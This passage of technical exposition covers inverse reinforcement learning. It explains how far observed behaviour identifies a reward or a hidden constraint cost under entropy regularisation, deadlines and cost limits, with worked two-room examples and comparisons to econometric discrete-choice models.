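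The weight τ > 0 sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. Cao and colleagues chose this model because an ordinary optimal policy usually takes a single action in each state and jumps to another when the reward changes a little. A regularised policy changes smoothly with the reward, which makes it easier to invert.

Let V(s) be the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that the agent can expect from s onwards, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. In each state the agent chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise Σ p(a) Q(s, a) + τ H(p). The solution is

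V(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/τ) and π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

To check it, substitute Q(s, a) = V(s) + τ log π(a | s) into the objective, which becomes

V(s) − τ Σₐ p(a) log( p(a)/π(a | s) ).

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and π. It is never negative, and it is zero only if p = π. So π is the only best choice, and its value is V(s).

These are the soft Bellman equations, called "soft" because they replace the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which exceeds the maximum by at most τ log m. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that one round of updating any two candidate Q-functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. The equations therefore have exactly one solution.

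In the two-room process with τ = 1 and a reward of 1 for staying in room 1, the values are V = (10.94, 11.70). The agent leaves room 0 with probability 0.665 and stays in room 1 with probability 0.844. With τ = 0.1, it makes the better choice more than 99.9 per cent of the time in each room.

### From the policy back to the reward

Suppose the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and τ. Taking logarithms of the policy equation gives τ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replace Q by its definition and solve for the reward:

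r(s, a) = τ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The last two terms are a member of U, so every reward that explains π is τ log π plus a member of U.

The converse also holds. Take any policy that gives every action positive probability and any function v on states, and define r by the same formula with v in place of V. Then r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] = τ log π(a | s) + v(s). Put this into the soft maximum:

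τ log Σₐ exp( log π(a | s) + v(s)/τ ) = v(s) + τ log Σₐ π(a | s) = v(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equations for this reward. The solution is unique, so v is the value function and π is the optimal policy.

The feasible set is therefore τ log π + U, which is one equivalence class. Cao and colleagues proved an equivalent statement, that the observer can choose any value function and each choice determines one reward. A policy has n(m − 1) free probabilities, which leaves n dimensions of the reward undetermined, and U has dimension n. Watching one such agent is as informative as comparing the returns of all policies, and a known τ also fixes the scale of the reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

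The remaining ambiguity can be seen in an agent that picks both actions with equal probability in both rooms. Its reward could be zero everywhere, with V = 6.93 in each room, or it could be (0, −0.9, 0.1, 1), the member of U with η = (0, 1). Under the second reward, the agent receives −0.9 for entering room 1, 0.1 for each step it stays there and 1 for leaving. Both actions are then worth 6.24 in room 0 and 7.24 in room 1, so the entropy bonus makes the agent choose evenly.

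Every feasible set also contains r = τ log π, which corresponds to V = 0. This formula contains neither γ nor P, so the reward fits the policy under any discount factor and any dynamics. For the agent that likes room 1, it is (−1.09, −0.41, −0.17, −1.86). An agent with this reward could ignore the future and still act the same way. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the candidate rewards are exactly the scaled logarithms of candidate policies, a common form of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to behaviour cloning, so the reward it finds holds no more information than the cloned policy.

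The formula also shows that the rewards for rarely taken actions are hard to estimate. For an action the agent takes once in a thousand visits to a state, τ log π is −6.9τ. For one it takes once in ten thousand visits, the value is −9.2τ. An observer needs many visits to tell these apart. If the true probability is zero, as under a strict prohibition, no finite reward fits.

### The same ambiguity in econometrics

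Economists model decisions about education, work, retirement or fertility as dynamic discrete choices. A person in an observed state chooses among a few alternatives. Each alternative has a systematic payoff, which the analyst wants to know, and a random shock, which only the person sees. The person chooses the alternative with the highest total of payoff, shock and expected future value. The choices look random to the analyst only because the shocks are hidden.

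Kang proves this is the same model if the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, which is a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. The probability that alternative a has the highest sum of Q-value and shock is then exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and the expected highest sum is log Σ exp(Q(s, a)). These are the soft Bellman equations with τ = 1. An observer therefore can't tell from records of states and actions whether an agent randomises on purpose or reacts to shocks the observer doesn't see.

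John Rust had shown in 1994 that data don't identify such models in general. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that the analyst has to fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference alternative. For each way of fixing them, exactly one set of payoffs for the other alternatives matches the observed choices. They proved this for two periods and noted that the proof extends to any finite number. With the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks given, one free number per state remains, as in U.

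Even when the reference payoffs are unknown, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the person takes alternative i now, the reference alternative next period, and the best alternatives after that. In the second, the person takes the reference alternative in both periods and the best alternatives after that. The data don't determine how much of the difference comes from today's payoff.

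The usual remedy is the normalisation that produced the entry fee: set the payoff of one action in each state, called the anchor, to zero. The anchor's equation then contains only known quantities and V:

V(s) = γ E[V(s′)] − τ log π(anchor | s),

where the expectation is over next states after the anchor action. Take the agent that likes room 1, with "stay" as the anchor. In room 0 the equation is V = 0.9V + 1.094, so V = 10.94. In room 1 it is V = 0.9V + 0.170, so V = 1.70. The formula for the reward then gives (0, 9, 0, −10), a bonus of 9 for entering room 1 and a charge of 10 for leaving it.

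The true reward was 1 for each step of staying there. The two rewards belong to the same equivalence class and produce the same behaviour in this process. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, since it rules out no behaviour. But the recovered numbers are the agent's real payoffs only if the analyst knows what the anchor action is worth in every state. This assumption is plausible in Rust's model of when to replace bus engines, because the anchor is replacement and its cost is specified in the model. In the two rooms the assumption is false, and the error would matter if the door changed. If "move" from room 0 failed half the time, an agent that maximised the recovered reward alone would collect 9 for every attempt. It would leave room 1 as soon as it got there to try the door again, whereas an agent with the true reward would stay.

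Fixing the discount factor is an even bigger assumption. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 proof that any dynamic model of this kind matches the same data as a static one, in which future rewards have no weight. The static model with reward τ log π is an example. Magnac and Thesmar show that an analyst can recover the discount factor by assuming that the difference between the two plans above is the same in two different states, provided a further technical condition holds. That assumption has to come from knowledge of the application.

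### What a deadline adds

All members of U are undetectable because their effect cancels along a trajectory except for η(s₀). If the process stops after the action at time T, one more term remains and the total is η(s₀) − γᵀ⁺¹η(s_T₊₁). The agent can influence the final state s_T₊₁, so shaping may change its behaviour near the deadline. On the last step, an agent that earns 1 for staying in room 1 has no preference in room 0 and moves with probability one half. An agent with the anchored reward moves with probability 0.9999 to collect the bonus of 9.

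*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) shows when a deadline is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. It assumes deterministic dynamics, a fixed starting state and a reward function that does not change over time. In its model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the frequencies of trajectories determine their total rewards up to a constant. The paper calls this weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means that the reward of every state-action pair is also determined up to a constant. It requires enough different trajectories to solve a system of linear equations for the individual rewards.

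Whether there are enough depends on a graph with one point for every state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If the agent can get from any pair to any other, the reward is strongly identifiable at some horizon exactly when the graph is aperiodic, which means that no number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. One pair that can follow itself makes the graph aperiodic, and the two-room process has such pairs because the agent can repeat "stay". From "stay" in room 0, the agent can reach each of the four pairs in exactly two steps. Kim and colleagues prove that a horizon of twice that number is long enough, which here means a horizon of four.

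If a second door to the other room replaces "stay", the agent is in room 0 at every even step and in room 1 at every odd step, whatever it does. Raising the reward of both actions in room 0 by the same amount then adds the same total to every trajectory, so the change can't be detected at any horizon. Kim and colleagues give an algorithm that checks for such cycles in time proportional to the number of arrows. They suggest that neuroscientists who want to infer what mice value in a maze should let the mice stand still.

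This advice works only if the mouse knows when the trial ends and the end state has no further value to it, or at least a known value. Magnac and Thesmar had found that a terminal date doesn't solve the problem, because payoffs in their model can change from one period to the next and the analyst must fix the reference payoff in each. If the reward stays the same over time, the observer can also use behaviour close to the deadline to learn about rewards long before it.

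The result can fail when transitions are random. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a uniformly random state. One state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, but the agent can't make visits to that state more likely, so it behaves as it would with a constant reward. When actions never affect the next state, U contains every reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues found the general condition for finite horizons. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the discounted time the agent expects to spend in each state. If all states are reachable at the horizon and the terminal reward is known, a reward that is constant over time is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the number of linearly independent lists equals the number of states. The counterexample fails this condition because all its lists are identical.

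Knowing the form of the reward can help even without a deadline. If the reward depends only on the state, the differences between actions in log π come entirely from where the actions lead. In the two rooms, the log odds of moving would be 0.9(V₁ − V₀)/τ in room 0 and the negative of that in room 1. The observer can then calculate V₁ − V₀, which fixes the reward up to a constant. The observer can also test the assumption, because the two log odds must sum to zero. The agent that likes staying in room 1 has log odds of 0.69 and −1.69, so no reward that depends only on the room explains its behavior. Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions both for such a reward to exist and for it to be unique.

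In *Learning true objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) use linear algebra to express several notions of identifiability for regularised agents with a finite horizon, and demonstrate them on a grid world. Their method can use prior knowledge in the form of features, which are known functions whose weighted sum is the reward. Behaviour determines the weights if no nonzero combination of the features lies in the ambiguous subspace. The deterministic expert who weighed time in room 0 against the effort of moving was compatible with any weight from 0.1 to 1, but a regularised agent's behaviour would determine both weights exactly, because no nonzero combination of those two features lies in U.

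### Data sources ordered by the ambiguity they leave

Policies are only one kind of evidence about a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2022) compared several kinds, assuming unlimited data. Each kind of evidence divides all rewards into groups, where the rewards in a group would produce the same evidence. One kind is less ambiguous than another if its groups subdivide the other's. A kind of evidence is good enough for a purpose, such as computing an optimal policy, if all the rewards in each group serve that purpose equally well.

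Skalse and colleagues also let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the next state, which creates another ambiguity. If a door works half the time, a reward of 2 for getting through has the same expected value as a reward of 1 for trying. They call a change in R that preserves these expected values S′-redistribution. This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on s and a.

| Data | What the data leave open |
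|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of all possible pieces of trajectory | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Q-values | S′-redistribution |
| Exact returns of all trajectories from the start | Shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Entropy-regularised policy | Shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

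Data sources are only partially ordered by how much ambiguity they leave about the reward. For example, Q-values rule out shaping but not redistribution, while returns rule out redistribution among reachable transitions but not all shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

Noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones. If a person always prefers the better of two trajectories, their choices reveal only how the trajectories rank. If the person makes more mistakes when the two are close in value, the mistake rate also shows how large the difference is. A regularised agent's randomness is informative for the same reason. In both cases, the observer must know exactly how the errors depend on the rewards.

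### When people do not fit the model

People are not entropy-regularised optimisers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites evidence that human demonstrations differ measurably from simulated ones, that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, and that they care about risk. By the theorem, any policy that gives every action positive probability fits some reward perfectly, even the policy of someone who has misunderstood the task, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

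Skalse and Abate therefore ask which errors in the model are harmless, meaning that the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, whatever the true reward is. For the entropy-regularised model, only an error in the weight τ is harmless. If the observer uses 2τ instead of τ, the inferred reward doubles, up to a member of U, and the ranking stays the same.

A related model tolerates more error in its assumptions about the agent's behaviour if the aim is only to find the best policy. A Boltzmann-rational agent also chooses actions with exponential probabilities, but it uses the ordinary optimal values, without an entropy bonus. An observer who assumes this model infers the right optimal actions as long as the real agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A regularised agent doesn't always meet this condition, because it may prefer an action with less reward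 that leads to more entropy later. People might meet it in simple tasks, but are unlikely to in tasks where they make systematic mistakes.

Even a small error in the discount factor can make a planner choose the wrong policy. Suppose the agent has γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for staying in room 1. At this discount factor, U contains (0, 16, −4, −20), and adding it to the agent's reward gives (0, 16, −3, −20), which explains the behaviour just as well. A planner that uses this second reward with γ = 0.9 gets a discounted total of −11 for "move to room 1, then stay", about −10.5 for moving at every step and 0 for staying in room 0. It therefore stays in room 0, although moving to room 1 and staying there is better under the agent's actual reward. The same thing happens when the discount factors are closer together, if a larger member of U is added. Skalse and Abate prove that, whenever actions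 affect the next state at all, the rewards that fit under one discount factor can be as far apart as possible under another, on a scale of how differently they rank policies.

They prove the same for a change in dynamics, however slight, this time using S′-redistribution. If a door never failed during the demonstrations, the behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for a failed attempt. That reward could be minus a million, which would dominate every decision once the door failed one time in a hundred. This argument doesn't apply to rewards that depend only on s and a, where the damage depends on how U changes with the dynamics.

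These are worst cases over all the rewards that fit the data, so an algorithm that picks one of them may do better. Skalse and Abate mention 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, which used several models of human behaviour from psychology. In these experiments, a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

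## What constraints add to the ambiguity, 2023

The entropy-regularised agent in Cao and colleagues' theorem is free to choose any policy, but a limit on cost makes behaviour less informative about the reward. Suppose a driver is allowed to use the fast lane for at most three quarters of a journey and uses it for exactly that much. The driving would look the same whether the driver wanted to use the lane slightly more or far more. In 2023, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out how much ambiguity such limits add when the observer knows the limits but not the reward. Their theorem also shows how much an observer who knows the reward can learn about a hidden cost.

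### Which rewards fit a constrained agent

The agent's problem is now

maximise ⟨μ, r⟩ − f(μ) subject to the flow constraints and ⟨μ, cᵢ⟩ ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, k.

The regulariser f is convex, which means that its value at a mixture of two occupancy measures is at most the same mixture of its values at each. When f = 0, the problem is the ordinary CMDP. For the entropy-regularised agent, f(μ) is −τ times the average entropy of the policy over the states the agent visits.

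Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a convex penalty on action probabilities is also convex in the occupancy measure μ, which isn't obvious because a policy is a ratio of entries of μ. They also prove that a strictly convex penalty remains strictly convex on the set of occupancy measures, because two different occupancy measures always belong to policies that differ in some state both of them visit. Strict convexity ensures that the agent has exactly one optimal occupancy measure.

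A subgradient of f at μ is a vector g with f(μ′) ≥ f(μ) + ⟨g, μ′ − μ⟩ for every μ′. Where f is smooth, the only subgradient is the gradient ∇f(μ), whose entries are the rates at which f increases with each entry of μ. For entropy, ∇f(μ) = τ log π, the same term as in the 2021 result.

The main theorem (Theorem 4.5 in the 2023 paper) then reads as follows. An occupancy measure μ that satisfies the constraints is optimal for the reward r if and only if

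r = g + u + Σ ξᵢcᵢ − w,

where

- g is a subgradient of f at μ;
- u is any member of the shaping subspace U;
- each multiplier ξᵢ is at least zero, and is zero unless constraint i is active, i.e. ⟨μ, cᵢ⟩ = bᵢ;
- w has no negative entries, and is zero on every state-action pair that the agent uses.

The last term is the cone of unused actions from the linear programme. The third term is new. An observer can add any non-negative multiple of an active constraint's cost to the reward without changing the behaviour, because the agent would like to do more of what the constraint limits but cannot.

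One half of the proof shows that μ is optimal if r has this form. Let μ′ be any other permitted occupancy measure. The difference in reward, ⟨μ′ − μ, r⟩, has four parts. The part from g is at most f(μ′) − f(μ), by the definition of a subgradient. The part from u is zero. For an active constraint, ⟨μ, cᵢ⟩ equals bᵢ and ⟨μ′, cᵢ⟩ is at most bᵢ, so the third part is not positive. Finally, ⟨μ, w⟩ = 0 and ⟨μ′, w⟩ ≥ 0, and w is subtracted in r, so the fourth part is not positive either. The difference in reward is therefore at most the difference in regularisation, f(μ′) − f(μ), so μ is optimal.

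Proving the other half, that no further rewards fit, requires convex analysis. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour rewrite the constraints as a penalty that is zero for permitted occupancy measures and infinite for all others. A reward then fits exactly when it is a subgradient of f plus this penalty. By a theorem of Moreau and Rockafellar, each such subgradient is the sum of a subgradient of f and a subgradient of the penalty. The penalty's subgradients form the normal cone, the set of directions that point out of the permitted set at μ. The flow equations and the active inequalities generate this cone.

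The splitting step needs Slater's condition. The paper states this as requiring the permitted set to have a non-empty relative interior, which every non-empty convex set has. The proofs use a stronger condition, that some policy gives every state-action pair a positive frequency and keeps every cost strictly below its threshold. Hard constraints violate this stronger condition. For example, if the threshold b is 0 and a forbidden action has cost 1, every permitted policy gives that action zero frequency.

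The halfway expert in the two rooms shows the terms at work without regularisation. It has the occupancy measure (0.5, 0.05, 0.45, 0), and a limit of 0.45 on time in room 1 is active. Its only unused pair is (1, move). With f = 0 the rewards that fit are

U + ξ(0, 0, 1, 1) − w(0, 0, 0, 1), with ξ, w ≥ 0.

Setting ξ = w = 1 gives (0, 0, 1, 0), the true reward of 1 for staying in room 1. An observer who ignores the constraint can't find this reward or an equivalent one, because the expert's two corners aren't equally good under this reward.

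### Two ways to lose the 2021 result

Cao and colleagues found that the feasible set is τ log π + U, a single equivalence class that contains the true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give two examples in which this fails, one with a constraint and one with a different regulariser. Both have a single state and two actions. The occupancy measure is then the pair of action probabilities, and U consists of the constant vectors, so only d, the second action's reward minus the first's, can matter. The true reward is (0, 2), so d = 2.

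In the first example (Example 4.4), the agent has entropy regularisation with τ = 1 and may take the second action at most three quarters of the time. Without this cap, it would take the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88, so the cap is active and the agent chooses (1/4, 3/4). An observer who applies the 2021 formula gets d = log(3/4) − log(1/4) = ln 3, about 1.10, but the true reward is not in this equivalence class. According to the theorem, the rewards that fit are those with d ≥ ln 3, since every agent that would take the second action at least three quarters of the time without the cap ends up at the cap. The behaviour therefore no longer identifies a single equivalence class.

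The second example (Example 4.8) has no constraint. Its regulariser is half the squared length of the vector of probabilities, (μ₁² + μ₂²)/2, which also favours even choices. For d between −1 and 1, the agent takes the second action with probability (1 + d)/2, so an observer can calculate d exactly. At d = 1 this probability reaches 1, so the agent with d = 2 always takes the second action, and the observer learns only that d is at least 1. The cone of unused actions returns because this regulariser does not guarantee that every action keeps a positive probability.

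The theorem gives the remaining combinations in the same way:

| Regulariser | No cap: behaviour | Rewards that fit | Cap of 3/4: behaviour | Rewards that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | (0.12, 0.88) | d = 2 | (0.25, 0.75) | d ≥ 1.10 |
| Half squared length | (0, 1) | d ≥ 1 | (0.25, 0.75) | d ≥ 0.5 |
| None | (0, 1) | d ≥ 0 | (0.25, 0.75) | d ≥ 0 |

Entropy regularisation without a cap is the only case with an exact answer. The three capped agents behave identically, so an observer who doesn't know the regulariser can't tell which lower bound applies.

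With an entropy bonus, unlike with the squared length, the agent always gives every action some probability. Giving an unused action a tiny probability ε raises the bonus by about τε log(1/ε) and lowers the reward by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Since log(1/ε) grows without bound as ε shrinks, the gain exceeds the loss for small enough ε. With the squared length, the gain is also only a fixed multiple of ε, so a large enough difference in reward outweighs it and the action stays unused.

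A regulariser is steep if its gradient grows without bound as the policy approaches one that omits an action. Under a steep regulariser and Slater's condition, w drops out of the theorem and the feasible set is ∇f(μᴱ) + U plus the cone of active constraint costs. Entropy is steep, and so is relative entropy, which penalises departures from a default policy π₀ and has the gradient τ log(π/π₀), provided the default gives every action some probability. Relative entropy can describe an agent with habits, but an observer who gets the habits wrong will include them in the inferred reward. The squared length is not steep, and neither is sparse Tsallis entropy, which in a single state differs from the squared length only by a constant and a change of sign. Some imitation-learning methods use sparse Tsallis entropy because it lets the agent drop bad actions altogether.

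Steepness guarantees a simple identifiability result only when the set of actions is finite. With a continuum of actions, any single action usually has probability zero, even when the agent spreads its choices over all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) therefore add a second subspace to U, containing all reward changes on sets of state-action pairs that the expert visits with probability zero.

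This additional ambiguity is harmless in the original environment. If f is strictly convex, every reward that fits has the expert's occupancy measure as its only optimum under the same constraints. In the capped example, planners with d = 1.10 and d = 50 both choose (1/4, 3/4) if they respect the cap.

### The constraint as a price

The multipliers have a direct interpretation. Move the constraint terms in the theorem to the other side:

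r − Σ ξᵢcᵢ = g + u − w.

The right-hand side is the condition for μ to be optimal without any cost limits. So a constrained agent with reward r behaves like an unconstrained agent whose reward is reduced by a penalty ξᵢ for each unit of cost i. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this (their Proposition 3.4) using Lagrangian duality, which replaces each limit with a penalty just large enough that the agent has no reason to exceed the limit. In the capped example, the penalty is 2 − ln 3, about 0.90. It lowers the reward from (0, 2) to (0, ln 3), about (0, 1.10), and an unconstrained agent with that reward takes the second action exactly three quarters of the time.

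The Lagrange multiplier depends on more than the constraint cost. If the second action's probability is capped at b, the multiplier is 2 − ln(b/(1 − b)). It rises from 0.90 at b = 3/4 to 2 at b = 1/2 and 6.6 at b = 0.01, and at b = 0 no finite multiplier is large enough to enforce the cap. It also increases with the second action's reward and, in a process with many states, depends on the dynamics.

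The equivalence is exact only if f is strictly convex. Without regularisation, the constrained optimum is one of the penalised problem's optima, and there can be others. With the reward (0, 1), the same cap and no regulariser, the constrained agent again chooses (1/4, 3/4). The Lagrange multiplier is 1, which reduces the reward to (0, 0), so every policy is optimal in the penalised problem, including always taking the second action. The halfway expert's multiplier is also 1, and the penalised reward, (0, 0, 0, −1), makes "move to room 1, then stay" just as good as the expert's policy.

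### Ignoring the constraint

Because of this equivalence, one could run ordinary IRL on the demonstrations without modelling constraints and let the recovered reward include the penalty. This also makes the software simpler. The standard formulation of ICRL has three nested searches, for the cost c, the multiplier ξ and the policy. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the search for the multiplier is unnecessary if the class of candidate costs is a convex cone. In that case, whenever c is a candidate, so is ξc for every ξ ≥ 0, so a method can learn the product directly. The problem then becomes IRL with a partly known reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* has a baseline of the same form, "Known Reward IRL", which adds an inferred constraint term to the known reward.

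*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang et al., 2025) calls this approach inverse reward correction and compares how many samples it and ICRL need to estimate the feasible set to a given accuracy. The bound for the correction is lower by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. The paper attributes the difference to an additional step in ICRL, which has to estimate whether each action would have earned more reward than the expert's policy. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that every ICRL method must need more samples.

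The learned correction is right only for the environment that produced it. Suppose the observer in the capped example knows the reward (0, 2) and learns the correction (0, −0.90). If the second action is worth 3 instead of 2 in a new task, the corrected reward is (0, 2.10), and the agent takes the second action 89 per cent of the time, well above the cap. Yue and colleagues make the general point that a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel the correction.

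If the reward is unknown, ignoring the constraint causes errors in the opposite direction too. Give the entropy-regularised agent from the two rooms (τ = 1, reward 1 for staying in room 1) a limit of 0.45 on time in room 1. Without the limit it would spend 0.71 of its discounted time there. With it, the price is 1.01, and the agent moves into room 1 with probability 0.39 and stays there with probability 0.63. An observer who ignores the limit recovers

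r − 1.01c = (0, 0, −0.01, −1.01), up to a member of U.

This reward is slightly lower in room 1 than in room 0. If someone later removes the limit, a planner that maximises the recovered reward never leaves room 0, whereas the agent would earn 1 for every step it stayed in room 1.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour raise this objection and a second one, that the class of candidate rewards must be rich enough to include the penalty for time in room 1. If the observer assumes that the reward is some multiple of (0, 0, 1, 0), no candidate fits the constrained agent, because no multiple of this vector reproduces that penalty. An observer who knows about the limit needs only that one feature. They also give a stronger form of the first objection, which is that under a steep regulariser, a recovered reward is certain to work under all thresholds and all nearby dynamics only if it is correct up to a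 constant.

Similar problems occur when several agents share a constraint. Ren and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games*, consider agents that jointly control a system with linear dynamics and random noise, such as two cars that each follow a target path and must not collide. Each agent's cost function has a linear term that encodes its target path. An active collision constraint adds a contribution to this term, scaled by the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, so at first only the sum of the two can be inferred from the observed policies. A sharp turn can mean that the driver's target path bends or that the other car was in the way. Ren and Kamgarpour take the constraints as known and separate the two parts using the rule that an inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero. They acknowledge that the resulting equations can have several solutions, and their algorithm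 selects one.

### Known reward, hidden cost

In many applications the reward is easier to specify than the constraints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the task ("do this"), which a simple reward can often specify, from the restrictions ("do not do that"), which its method learns from demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't treat the case where the reward is known and the constraints are not, but whether the constraints are then identifiable follows from their theorem.

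Suppose the observer knows the reward r, the regulariser f, the dynamics and γ, and sees the expert's policy. One constraint with an unknown cost c and an unknown threshold b is active, with ξ > 0, and the regulariser is steep. Then w = 0 and the theorem gives r = ∇f(μ) + u + ξc. Solving for the cost gives

ξc ∈ r − ∇f(μ) + U.

With entropy regularisation, this set is r − τ log π + U. The observer knows r, τ, π and U, so the cost is identifiable up to a member of U and a positive factor. Conversely, every cost c of this form is consistent with the expert's behaviour when its threshold is set to the expert's total cost, ⟨μ, c⟩.

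In the capped example, r − ∇f(μ) is (0, 2) − (−0.39, 0.71) = (0.39, 1.29). Subtracting the constant 0.39 leaves (0, 0.90), which is the true cost (0, 1) times the multiplier 2 − ln 3. The behaviour doesn't determine how 0.90 factors into a cost and a multiplier. A cost of 10 for the second action, with a threshold of 7.5 and a multiplier of 0.09, fits equally well.

The two-room agent with the limit of 0.45 is a better test, since U is larger there. From its action probabilities the observer calculates

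r − log π = (0.49, 0.94, 1.45, 1.01).

With "stay" as the reference action, this becomes 1.01 × (0, 9, 0, −9), a multiple of the refundable entry fee, even though it looks nothing like a charge for time in room 1. The observer has found the right equivalence class and, if the cost is in the same units as the true one, the right price.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a learning method with the same structure. It maximises a known reward plus an entropy bonus while keeping the difference between the learner's and the expert's features (known functions of behaviour) within a budget. Each feature has a non-negative dual weight, so the learned penalty is a weighted sum of features. In the terms used here, the weights describe the product ξc, so they already include the multiplier ξ.

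An error in the assumed reward can reverse the inferred rule. Suppose the observer of the capped agent believes the reward is (0, 1) instead of (0, 2). An unconstrained agent with that reward would take the second action 73 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 75 per cent observed. The formula then gives a cost of (0, −0.10), which is equivalent to a positive cost on the first action. The observer concludes that the agent may take the first action at most a quarter of the time. This rule permits always taking the second action, which the true rule forbids. Believing that τ is 2 instead of 1 has the same effect, since 2 ln 3 is more than 2.

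If the regulariser isn't steep, w returns and the observer can also raise the cost of unused actions: ξc lies in r − g + U plus the cone of the vectors e(s, a) for unused pairs. For the halfway expert, with f = 0, this gives

ξc = (0, 0, 1, 0) + w(0, 0, 0, 1), up to a member of U.

The true cost has w = 1. With w = 0, the cost counts only the steps on which the agent stays in room 1. Both costs are consistent with the expert's behavior at a threshold of 0.45, but they permit different policies. The policy "move at every step" scores 0.474 under the true cost, which is over the threshold, and 0 under the other, so an observer of this expert can't tell whether it is allowed.

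Yue and colleagues also describe which costs fit an unregularised expert, based on what each action leads to. If an action the expert avoids would bring more reward than the expert's policy, it must also bring more cost, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. They also require that all the actions an expert uses in a state lead to the same expected cost. The halfway expert does not meet this requirement, because in room 0 it sometimes stays and sometimes moves, and moving leads to a discounted total cost of 9, compared with 4.5 for the policy as a whole. The description holds under an additional assumption from earlier work, which must exclude experts who randomise to use up a budget.

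### Cost and threshold move together

A cost has no meaning without its threshold. Take any function η on states, let u = (E − γP)η, and choose a factor α > 0. The pairs

(c, b) and (α(c + u), α(b + (1 − γ)⟨ν₀, η⟩))

permit exactly the same policies, because u raises every policy's total by as much as the threshold rises, and α multiplies both sides of the inequality. The multiplier becomes ξ/α, which keeps the agent's trade-off between reward and cost the same.

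If the agent can reach every state, and some policies break the limit while others stay strictly within it, there are no other equivalent pairs. The threshold then defines a hyperplane through the interior of the polytope of occupancy measures, and no other hyperplane separates the permitted policies from the rest. Two costs that define the same hyperplane can differ only by a member of U and a positive factor.

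In the capped example, η can turn a limit on one action into a requirement to take the other. Subtracting 1 from both costs and from the threshold changes (0, 1) with threshold 3/4 into (−1, 0) with threshold −1/4. The constraint then changes from taking the second action at most three quarters of the time to taking the first at least a quarter of the time. With only two actions, these are the same rule, so no demonstration could show which version the agent has in mind.

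Knowing the threshold b in advance removes only one of the cost's n + 1 undetermined dimensions (n for U and one for the factor α), because it adds a single equation, which ties α to η. With b = 3/4, for example, the cost (0.375, 0.875) permits the same policies as (0, 1). To determine the cost completely, an observer would also have to know the cost of some action in every state, as with the anchor in econometrics.

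The result is encouraging for someone who wants only to keep a new agent within the expert's limits in the same environment. The threshold is the expert's own total cost, so under a steep regulariser every cost in the recovered class permits the same policies. One expert's policy therefore determines which policies are permitted, including those with very different rewards, even though the cost itself remains ambiguous. The observer doesn't need to see a violation or a second expert. The difference between what the expert does and what its reward alone would have led it to do gives the direction of the limit, and the expert's behaviour gives a point on it.

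This applies to limits on the expected total cost, which are linear in the occupancy measure μ. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes these cumulative constraints from constraints on individual trajectories, which can be more restrictive. Two policies can have the same μ, and therefore the same expected cost, even if one uses its history to spread the cost evenly over trajectories and the other concentrates it in a few. No cost vector and threshold can express a constraint that allows one of these policies and forbids the other.

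### Inactive and multiple constraints

If the expert stays below the threshold, the constraint's multiplier is zero, the cost drops out of the theorem, and the expert behaves as it would under the reward alone. In the capped example, a limit of 0.9 has no effect because the agent would take the second action only 88 per cent of the time without it. The observer learns that the expert's policy is permitted and that no limit changes it, but learns nothing about where the limit lies or what it restricts.

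A barely active constraint is almost as hard to detect. With a cap of 0.88, just below what the agent would choose without it, the multiplier is 0.0076, and an observer would need more than 600,000 independent choices to distinguish it from zero by two standard errors. With the cap of 3/4, the multiplier is 0.90, and about 26 choices would be enough if the observer knew the reward exactly. An expert's choices therefore reveal more about a constraint when the expert's reward more strongly favors exceeding the limit.

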